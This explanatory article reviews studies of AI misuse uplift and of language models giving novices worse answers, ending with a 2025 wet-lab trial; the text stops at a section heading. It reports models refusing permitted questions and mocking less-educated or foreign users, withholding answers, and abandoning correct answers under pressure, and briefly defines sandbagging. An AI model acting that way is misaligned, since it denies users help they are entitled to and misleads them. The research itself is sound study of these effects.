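# When AI models answer novices worse: what studies of AI misuse uplift do and do not measure

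## What an uplift study measures, and where the user's skill enters

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI model changes people's success at a task. Researchers give one group of participants a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and leave a comparison group with the resources people would otherwise have, usually the internet. Uplift is how much better the first group does. Researchers have run these studies on software engineering, medicine and law, but much of the interest comes from AI safety, where the task is dangerous or dual-use (useful for both harmless and harmful ends). The participants in safety studies are often novices, people with little or no training in the field, though each study sets its own cut-off.

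Novices can get worse answers than experts from the same model. Suppose a professional baker and someone who has baked twice both ask why their bread is dense, and both loaves failed because the dough rose too briefly in a cold kitchen. The baker gives the flour, the amount of water and the age of the yeast, and mentions that the dough rose for an hour at 16°C. The model correctly replies that dough needs far longer than an hour in a room that cold. The novice writes that his bread is like a brick and asks what he did wrong. The model gives him a list of common mistakes that doesn't include the cold kitchen.

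A worse answer to a novice is a nuisance when the question is about bread, but when the task is dangerous, it might protect the public by giving less help to an unskilled person who means harm. It might also lead researchers to understate the danger. A trial that recruits novices measures the help those novices got, but a person planning an attack may already know the field, or may write as though they do.

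Developers and governments use these trials to decide when to release a model and how strong its safeguards must be. Many leading developers have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers without a human user. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that models are nearing the top scores on many benchmarks and that uplift studies can come closer to measuring real-world risk. Governments also want to know which attackers gain from AI. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organization RAND to run the trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) because little evidence existed on how AI changes the threat from hackers below the expert level.

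### The trial and its control group

Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign each one to work with or without the model. This makes the two groups alike on average in talent, schooling and motivation, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model, within the limits of chance. Both groups get the same task, time and test of success, which the researchers set in advance. If the real task would be too dangerous, participants do a harmless one that requires similar skills. Graders then score each participant, ideally without knowing who had the model.

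The control group works without the model and stands in for a world where the model does not exist. McCaslin and colleagues point out that "internet only" no longer means "no AI", because search engines now build AI into their results and AI-written text fills more of the web. Anthropic has dealt with this by defining its control condition as the online resources of 2023. Participants can also cheat. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. One of them observed that control patients in a drug trial can rarely get hold of the drug, whereas people in an internet-only group can easily open a model. For a laboratory trial in 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) supplied the laptops and blocked language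 models on both the devices and the network. AI use in the control group tends to shrink the measured effect, because it improves that group's performance.

Measured uplift depends on what the control group is allowed to use, even when nobody cheats. Some of the trials that Paskov and colleagues heard about gave the control group access to human experts or to other software. A model will usually help people less if they already have an expert tutor than if they only have a search engine, so two trials of the same model can find different uplift and both be accurate.

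Researchers can compare everyone who had access to the model, including people who hardly opened it, with everyone who did not. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for these experiments, treats the difference as the effect of offering access and separates it from the effect on people who used the system. The same document objects to the word "uplift", which RAND researchers have applied to any gain in human performance, the UK institute to help for bad actors, and OpenAI occasionally to the improvement of one model version over another. The word also implies a gain, but uplift can be zero or negative, because a model can leave its users no better off, or worse.

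### Three ways to state one result

Take an invented trial with 200 novices, half of them with a model and half without.

| Group | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and internet | 30 | 70 | 30% | 30 / 70 = 0.43 |
| Internet only | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20 / 80 = 0.25 |

The simplest measure is the difference in success rates, 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points, or 10 extra successes per hundred people. The ratio of the rates is 30% / 20% = 1.5, so a person with the model was 1.5 times as likely to succeed as a person without it. The odds ratio divides the odds of success (successes divided by failures) with the model by the odds without it, which gives 0.43 / 0.25, or about 1.7. Medical statisticians call the first two measures the risk difference and the risk ratio, even when the outcome is a success.

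A ratio reported without the underlying rates can be very misleading. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, give the example of a rate that rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and another that rises from 45% to 90%. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but the first change adds one success per thousand people and the second adds 450.

Odds ratios need more care still. Write p₁ for the success rate with the model and p₀ for the rate without it. Then

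odds ratio = (p₁ / p₀) × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁).

When success is rare in both groups, the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of rates. As success becomes more common, the difference between the two ratios grows. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011), in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, describe a hypothetical drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive, compared with 70% on placebo. The ratio of rates is 1.2 and the odds ratio is 2.4, so a reader who confuses them will think the drug more than doubles a patient's chance of survival. Researchers still report odds ratios largely because logistic regression, the standard way to adjust a yes-or-no result for differences between participants, produces them.

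In the invented trial, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −2 to +22 points. The interval includes zero, so researchers would report no statistically significant uplift. But it also includes a doubling of the success rate, so with groups of this size, a non-significant result does not rule out a large uplift.

### From question to answer to action

The table records who succeeded. The user's skill affects that outcome at three points between the question and the result, and the bread example illustrates each one.

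The beginner left the temperature of his kitchen out of his question because he did not know that it mattered. A content effect is a change in answer quality caused by what the question includes or leaves out. It arises while the person is writing the question. A model can sometimes correct for it by asking for the missing details, if the person can supply them.

The two people might instead send identical details, including the kitchen temperature, but one adds that he has never baked before and the other that she owns a bakery. If the model leaves the point about the cold out of its reply to the beginner to keep things simple, that is a voice effect, a change in answer quality that comes from how users sound or describe themselves when the question carries the same information. It arises as the model composes its answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable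 Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested for this effect by placing a short biography of the user before a multiple-choice question and changing only the biography. In one reply, Claude withheld an answer that it gave to other users, saying the subject seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

Finally, suppose both people receive the same correct and complete answer, which is to let the dough double in size, however long that takes. The professional waits until it has doubled. The beginner sees that it has risen a little after two hours, decides that is enough, and bakes another dense loaf. This is a use effect, a difference in results that comes from how well people check, follow up on and act on the same answer.

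Content and voice effects can both cause answer degradation, meaning that a model's answers to novices are less correct or less complete. Plainer wording alone is not degradation, so the beginner would have lost nothing if the model had explained the cold kitchen in everyday language. Use effects do not change the answer. The three effects mix in a long conversation, because a person who misreads one reply will ask a worse question next, but they are worth separating because they are overcome in different ways. A person can change how they sound by writing differently, while supplying the right details takes some knowledge of the subject, and acting well on an answer often takes practice.

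A trial that scores only the final result measures a model's maximum capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and its scores cannot be used to separate the two. One of the researchers who worked on the 2025 laboratory trial makes this point in a personal essay on the website of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models.

### Measured uplift and real uplift

Measured uplift is how much a model helped the participants in a trial on a particular task in the time they had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such a result. Under that template, the invented trial found that access to the model raised the success rate among 200 people without relevant training by an estimated 10 points (95% interval −2 to +22) over internet access alone, within the study period. Any broader claim would need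 further evidence.

Real uplift is how much a model would help people who intend harm, given their own skills, motivation and time. Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a trial, so they choose stand-ins and, as McCaslin and colleagues put it, have to make assumptions about which traits the stand-ins should share with real attackers. Students working for pay may give up sooner than a committed attacker would. Using a developer's own employees for convenience may bias the result in the opposite direction, because they are likely to have more technical skill than many attackers. According to the essay on METR's website, nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect of AI in biology.

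One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few years of getting better at using it. A trial measures how well users do today, but a decision to release a model often depends on how well they would do later.

Answer degradation could bear on measured and real uplift in three ways, and the invented trial helps show why each matters. Suppose that 35 of the 100 people with the model would have succeeded if it had answered them as well as it answers experts. The other 65 would have failed anyway, some of them despite having a good answer. Degradation has then prevented five successes, and measured uplift is 10 points instead of 15.

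People who intend harm may write much as the recruits did and get the same poor answers. Degradation then lowers both the measured uplift and the uplift these people would get, so the 10 points are a fair estimate for them as far as answer quality goes, and the model's weakness with beginners works as an accidental safeguard. Or they may get the full answers, because they know the field or can sound as if they do. Degradation then lowers only the measured uplift, and the trial misses a third of the help the model would give them.

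The remaining possibility is that degradation lowers real uplift for some people and not for others. Someone who can copy an expert's style but doesn't know which details to supply would avoid any loss from the voice effect but not the loss from the content effect. A trained person might lose nothing to either effect, but would also succeed more than 20% of the time without a model, so neither 10 points nor 15 would describe their uplift.

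## Do models answer worse when the user sounds like a novice?

The voice effect is the easiest of the three to test, because the test needs no human participants. If a model gets the same question right for a neuroscientist and wrong for a mechanic, and does so over hundreds of questions, the difference comes from who seemed to be asking. (Telling the model itself to play an expert is a separate technique.)

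In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that their models endorsed more misconceptions when the user appeared to be less educated. They called this sandbagging, a word that now more often means a model underperforming on purpose in a test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who built on that work, note that it used a single set of questions and models that were not available to the public, and that it did not report how the models did with no description of the user. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the models became less accurate for less educated users or more accurate for educated ones.

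### What a lower score can mean

A model can score lower for a novice without telling the novice anything false. Poole-Dayan and colleagues invented users such as Alexei, a man with little schooling from a small Russian village. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model of early 2024, imitated his broken English when it told him that a certain kind of chart is a bar graph. The answer was insulting but correct. When a less educated Russian user sent a school exam question about the energy released by different types of bomb, Claude declined to discuss weapons, though it answered the same question correctly without a user biography.

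A refusal counts as answer degradation, since the user gets less help than someone else would. It is less harmful than a false answer in one respect, because the user can see it and look elsewhere. Models also tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. This can lower accuracy too, but only when the user has proposed or disputed an answer.

### The biography experiment

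Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. They put the user biographies in front of 1,000 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They marked each reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal.

The main experiment used biographies of four fictional users: a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, an Indian astrophysicist with imperfect English, a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'", and Alexei, who had little schooling and poor English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than with no biography. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where Claude did significantly worse for the less educated users, Llama 3's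 drop was borderline and only for Alexei, and GPT-4's small drops could have been chance. Overall, accuracy fell furthest for Alexei.

These characters differ in more than education. Jimmy writes in dialect and talks about fishing, and the neuroscientist does neither. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, changing only the education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

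| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
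| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Less education lowered Claude's score on the science questions by 2.4 points when the biography described an American and by 25.5 points when it described an Iranian, so nearly all of the large effect came from the combination of little schooling and a foreign background. GPT-4 showed no significant change anywhere in the table, but its science score fell by two to three points with a different set of less educated biographies. This suggests that the details of a biography matter as much as the trait it is meant to convey.

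Llama 3's results do not fit the pattern of a penalty for novices. Its science score fell by more than 11 points with every biography, and it fell further for the educated American than for the less educated one. Personal details before a question seem to disrupt a small model whoever they describe. On TruthfulQA, however, the same model scored higher with every biography than with none, and highest with the less educated Iranian's.

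Country had mixed effects among highly educated users. The researchers changed the names, countries and universities in real doctoral students' online biographies. Claude scored 91% to 93% on science questions with the Iranian biographies, compared with 95.6% with no biography. With the Chinese biographies, its TruthfulQA score rose from 78% to 81–82%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same across countries.

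Part of Claude's loss came from refusals. It declined 3.6% of questions with no biography, 3.0% from less educated Americans, 3.8% from educated foreigners and 10.9% from less educated foreigners. For that last group, GPT-4 declined 0.03% and Llama 3 declined 1.83%. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. Claude withheld answers about weapons, drugs and nuclear power from less educated Iranians and Russians, and also answers about anatomy and women's health. The refusals on the first three topics look like a safeguard responding to who seemed to be asking, but those on anatomy and women's health are harder to explain that way.

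Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could learn from this to tell less educated people what they expect to hear. Training a model to avoid misleading people could also make it withhold information from those who seem unlikely to understand it. The researchers did not test either explanation.

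Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, but it covers models from around 2024. The results show that a voice effect can occur, but they are poor evidence of its size in later models.

### Newer models and harder questions

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on six models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025. They described each asker in a sentence. Some descriptions matched the question, such as a trainee researcher in biological rhythms asking about a pioneer of that field. They chose others at random from a large collection, so the same question might come from an aspiring shipbroker.

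The random descriptions did most of the damage, above all on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. These are the percentages correct for four of the models:

| Model | No description | Matching description | Random description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
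| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

The loss is much smaller in the later models. On GPQA, a set of difficult, expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry, neither kind of description significantly changed any model's accuracy.

A shipbroker works in an unrelated field, though, which is different from being a novice. The researchers tested three Claude models with askers who were all interested in the subject but differed in expertise. Low-authority askers included a high school student preparing a science fair project, while high-authority askers included a specialist who had written several books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 57.6% of PubMedQA questions correctly for low-authority askers and 56.2% for high-authority askers. On GPQA, its scores for the two groups were within half a point of each other. The older Claude 3 Sonnet scored about five points higher for high-authority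 askers on GPQA and about five points higher for low-authority askers on PubMedQA. Both gaps were statistically significant.

Accuracy dropped most clearly when the description of the user implied a low reading level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.5% on GPQA for the weakest readers and 53.8% for the most advanced. Claude 3 Sonnet had a gap of almost ten points on PubMedQA. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had no meaningful gap on either test. The descriptions for the weakest readers often suggested a child, and a model may leave out facts when it simplifies an answer for a child.

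Sounding like an expert could also lower accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 31.5% correctly when given no description of the user. Its accuracy fell to 16.0% for skeptical askers, such as a medical historian who insisted on primary sources, and to 14.5% for credulous askers.

Akpinar and colleagues also examined 2,000 cases in which a random description changed whether the answer was correct. Much of the lost accuracy came from withheld answers. In 868 cases the model claimed not to know something, often after answering the same question without the description. In 565 it remarked that the topic did not fit the person. For example, when a Colombian swimmer asked about the inventor of the hovercraft, the model replied only that the question seemed unrelated to swimming.

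Such failures are fairly easy to reduce. In all the runs behind the figures above, a standing instruction told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. A random description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on SimpleQA by 22% of its starting value without that instruction and by 0.3% with it. Companies write their own standing instructions for their products, so the same model may show a voice effect in one product and hardly any in another.

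AI products also increasingly store information about their users. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can extract a user's traits and history and apply them to later conversations, and finds that this information can lead a model to give false answers that suit the user. *PersonaDual* (2026), which describes a method for training a model to choose between personalized and objective reasoning, starts from the same pattern that Akpinar and colleagues found, that relevant personal details can improve accuracy and irrelevant ones interfere. A trial participant with a new account lacks the history that an account used for a year might hold.

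### Questions in imperfect English

A user's grammar and spelling are subtler clues to who they are than a biography, and researchers have tested the effect of these clues by rewriting questions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used software to rewrite standard test questions in beginner's English, with the typical mistakes of speakers of eight other languages. GPT-5.2, the newest commercial model in any of these experiments, scored 85.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when the questions were in standard English, and between 68.8% and 73.7% on the rewritten versions. Typing errors alone lowered its score by at most five points.

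A loss of 12 to 17 points is large for a strong model, but the user's voice may not be the cause. Beginner's English has a small vocabulary, and a technical question can lose its meaning when rewritten in simple words. The rewriting software is supposed to preserve the meaning, but on a test of grade-school mathematics all four models lost about the same amount, 19 to 22 points, although they ranged from GPT-5.2 to the small Llama 3. This pattern would appear if the rewriting had made about a fifth of the problems unanswerable for any reader. On a test of following instructions, however, the rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by 14 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by less than one, so the questions must still have contained most of what a model needed.

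In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to separate the components of fluency. They had a model translate each of a set of real users' Chinese requests into English at several levels of skill, which varied separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), each on a four-point scale. They then collected answers from 34 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and had another model grade the answers out of five.

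Answers were 0.04 to 0.14 points better for each extra point of fluency on one of these scales, so moving from the bottom of a scale to the top would gain about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, the researchers estimate that a model ten times as large gives answers about 0.2 points better. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but requests that were poorly organized or used a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weakness.

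The content and mechanics of a request had the strongest links with answer quality. Of the two, only mechanics is plausibly a matter of how the user sounds. A request that scores low on content has vague or undeveloped ideas, so it gives the model less information, and the answer will be worse whoever is asking. When the researchers compared requests with closely matched meanings, higher scores for content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, while better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. All the tasks involved writing, such as editing a text or composing a message. The graders' scores agreed only moderately with those of human readers, and they are weak evidence of whether a model would get a technical fact wrong.

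### The user's education inside the model

Researchers can read a user's apparent education from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and can change that apparent education by altering the activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of different schooling and recorded the activations that these produced in Llama 2, an open-weight model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's education from the activations, and it was right for 96% of conversations it had not seen before. They then added a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model wrote its reply, shifting them toward the pattern for college graduates or for people with little schooling. On all 30 test questions,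 GPT-4 could tell which reply was written with which shift. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later showed that a classifier using only the wording of the conversations predicts users' attributes about as well as the probes do, so the 96% does not prove that the model forms its own estimate of education. The experiment still shows that changing these activations changes the replies.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, applied the same approach to expertise at work. They averaged a model's activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", did the same for sentences from self-declared beginners, and subtracted the second average from the first. This difference is a direction in activation space that runs from novice to expert. They then asked three small open-weight models 2,000 questions from 20 occupations. Activations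 lay further toward the expert end when users mentioned a relevant job than when they mentioned an irrelevant one. Users' race, gender and income also shifted the activations, sometimes without visibly changing the answers.

Pushing the activations toward the expert end made the answers harder to read, with longer words and sentences, and pushing the other way made them easier. Fuentes and Mueller did not measure whether the answers were correct, so their result shows that the model adjusts its language to the user, not that its answers get worse. This adjustment can be weak. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4 to explain things at elementary, high school or graduate level, and readers correctly guessed the intended level only half the time. They thought most of the explanations were at high school level.

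One experiment did check correctness, and the model answered worse when the user seemed educated. The post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* describes a test on 1,000 grade-school math problems that Llama 2 had answered correctly. The user then insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason, and the model gave in 62% of the time. Pushing the model's activations toward an educated user raised that rate to 97%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 39%. A push of equal size in a meaningless direction had no effect.

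A follow-up reversed the roles, so that the model had the wrong answer and the user the right one. The model then accepted the correction 99.5% of the time after the push toward an educated user and 64% of the time after the opposite push. Whether an educated voice helps therefore depends on how often the user is right. If *q* is the share of disputes in which the user is right and the model wrong, and the model is right in all the others, the chance of ending with the correct answer is

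educated: 0.995*q* + 0.03(1 − *q*)

uneducated: 0.64*q* + 0.61(1 − *q*).

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.62. Users do better by sounding uneducated unless they are right in more than about 62% of disputes. A beginner who imitated an expert and argued with the model could get it to abandon correct answers. The exact figure applies only to an old model doing arithmetic, but the same trade-off would arise with any model that defers more to people who seem to know the subject.

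### What carries over to misuse trials

None of these experiments tested the voice effect on dual-use biology with a current model. The closest questions came from PubMedQA and the biology part of GPQA, and the newest models Akpinar and colleagues tested on them date from early 2025. They directly compared novices with experts only in Claude models from 2024. Liu and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, but they changed the wording of the questions, so their result doesn't separate the effect of voice from the effect of content.

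The biographies are also cruder than anything a trial participant would write. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom introduce themselves this way and that biographies written by a language model exaggerate stereotypes, which may inflate the effect. But real conversations do contain clues about the user. When Chen and colleagues had 19 people chat with Llama 2 about clothes, travel and exercise, their probes identified age, gender and education with an average accuracy of 78% after six turns. A novice in a trial could also reveal inexperience gradually, without stating it.

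Much of the drop in answer quality in these experiments came from a mismatch between the person and the topic. Participants in a misuse trial spend hours or weeks asking about one technical task, so a model has little reason to treat the topic as irrelevant to them. They resemble the student preparing a science fair project more than the shipbroker, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that kind of student about as well as specialists. This is a reason to expect a smaller voice effect in trials than the most striking figures from these experiments.

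A long project, however, can magnify a small gap in accuracy. Claude 3 Opus answered 94.1% of science questions correctly for the educated American and 91.7% for the less educated one, a difference that hardly matters to someone with a single question. But if a project needs 20 correct answers in a row and errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 is about 30% for the educated user and 18% for the less educated one. Users can catch some errors by questioning the answers, which would narrow the gap if it worked equally well for everyone. It did not in the Llama 2 experiment, where the model rejected more than a third of valid corrections after being pushed toward an uneducated user.

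## What novices fail to ask: the 2025 wet-lab trial and its transcripts

Real novices have to work out what to ask, often while something is going wrong, whereas the experiments with invented users used questions that someone else had already written. The fullest record of novices doing this comes from the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants did wet-lab work (hands-on work with cells and DNA), and the researchers kept their chat logs and notebooks. In November 2026, another team used those records to check what participants had done with the models' advice.

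Earlier wet-lab trials had ten participants or fewer. In one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task. Some had only the internet, and others also had ChatGPT. A pilot this small can show whether a study design is workable, but each person is a tenth of the sample, so chance can easily hide a real effect or produce a false one.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

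Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people and set the cut-off for a novice at two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, half came from biological subjects, and those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with a general average of 100. Many of them probably knew some biology vocabulary even though they had barely used a pipette. People with no scientific background might ask much worse questions.

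Each participant worked alone on five tasks. The first was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA into a larger molecule (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The tasks resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and used only low-risk materials.

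Participants received goals but no instructions. They knew what a successful sample had to look like and had a list of available materials, some of them useless. They could attempt each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions, but they could not study the subject at home. With no instruction sheet to copy into a chat, they had to decide which details to give a model.

The control group of 76 people had only the internet. The other 77 could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, from August, GPT-5. Before random assignment, everyone took four hours of training in using language models, which covered writing prompts, working with images and guarding against false answers, all with general examples. Since both groups took the training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

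The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block answers about dangerous biology. The models could still refuse requests, but refusals were less likely to hinder participants than they would be in a public product. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with weaker safeguards than most attackers would face.

### Small differences in success

Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without them completed all three core tasks. The table gives each group's success rate on each task and the ratio between the two rates.

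| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

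None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, and the people with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and in fewer attempts. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because the people who kept attending may differ between the two groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances.

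Some of the apparent gain in virus production may come from greater success at cell culture, which participants had to complete before they could attempt to make a virus. About 14 of the 53 people who passed that stage with models went on to produce the virus (26%), compared with 9 of 42 without models (21%). Counting only people who passed that stage lowers the ratio of the two groups' success rates from 1.54 to about 1.2.

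Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks. They accounted for differences in participants' skill and task difficulty, and assumed that models have broadly similar effects on similar tasks. They estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%.

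The trial also had limited power to detect a real effect. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The main result is therefore fair evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

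The researchers had expected far more successes. These are the rates they assumed from pilot simulations when they chose the size of the trial, next to what happened:

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

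The researchers' assumptions were furthest off for cloning. They had expected models to help most with that task, by 27 percentage points, but it was the only one in which people with models did slightly worse. They had expected a gain of just five points in cell culture, but the gain was almost 14. Cloning starts with working out which pieces of DNA fit together, which a computer could do in principle, whereas cell culture depends more on careful handling.

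Final success rates can miss partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in cloning, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached it. (Active Site's summary of the trial reports this for 16 of 17 steps.) The evidence is weaker than 21 separate results would be, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few strong participants in one group can raise its totals at every step. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people get started and advance further, even when they didn't finish.

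### Did better users of models do better?

If novices failed because they used the models badly, people who used them well should have done better. Hong and colleagues had several measures of how people used the models, but none quite measures skill.

Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total usage over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although their training had covered images and a photograph is an obvious way to ask about cells that look unhealthy. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all usage.

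Neither token use nor image use clearly predicted success in cell culture, the only task for which the researchers could test this, as too few people completed the later ones. Each additional standard deviation of token use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). For image use, the figure was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). These intervals are wide enough to include a substantial benefit from heavier use.

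Prior experience with language models did not significantly change how much people gained from using them either. Those who reported more experience gained less, when they should have gained more if lack of practice were the problem, but this difference could easily be chance. Experience was also self-reported, and using a chatbot for other tasks, such as editing essays, may not prepare someone to ask it why a culture has died.

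Nonverbal reasoning was the strongest predictor the researchers found. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on that test had nearly twice the odds of success at cell culture, and the difference was about the same with models as without them. Higher scorers seem to have done better at laboratory work in general, with no sign that they were especially good at getting help from a model.

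The number of messages people send is a poor measure of how skillfully they use a model, because people ask for more help when they are stuck. A beginner whose bread comes out dense might send thirty messages without mentioning his cold kitchen, while another baker gets her answer with one. This can make heavy use appear linked to failure. Motivation can have the opposite effect, because a determined participant may write more prompts and also succeed more often for reasons unrelated to the model. The two effects can cancel out, making usage appear unrelated to success even if good prompts matter a great deal.

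Another problem with counting tokens is that one request for a long document can use more of them than ten short, well-chosen questions. Cell culture was also probably not the best task for detecting an effect of prompting, because people could learn much of it from videos. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The quality of a question could matter more in cloning, where the right choice of materials depended on details that the participant had to supply.

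### Two explanations from the researchers

By the time of the trial, models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Hong and colleagues give two main explanations for why this did not help novices more.

One explanation for the gap between the test results and the trial's small uplift is that the tests exaggerate how useful a model is to a beginner. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner will probably leave out some of those facts and may ask in a way that reveals inexperience. A beginner also may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If this explanation is right, untrained people outside the trial would get about the same small uplift.

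The other is that the trial understates what novices could achieve once they were good at using models. The wide range in usage and the missing images suggest that four hours of general training may not have been enough. The essay on METR's website adds that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Someone with a year to prepare could benefit from both the practice and the tools.

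Both explanations can be true, but they imply different things about how long the gap between a model's abilities and a novice's results will last. Novices who don't know which facts matter will keep leaving them out until they learn some biology, but those who never thought of sending a photograph can start doing so right away.

Participants' own opinions fit either explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful than they had believed, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped. The disappointed users may have received bad answers, asked bad questions or had problems with manual skill that no text could fix. Opinion surveys can't distinguish between these causes, but the transcripts and notebooks can to some extent.

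### What happened in the cloning task

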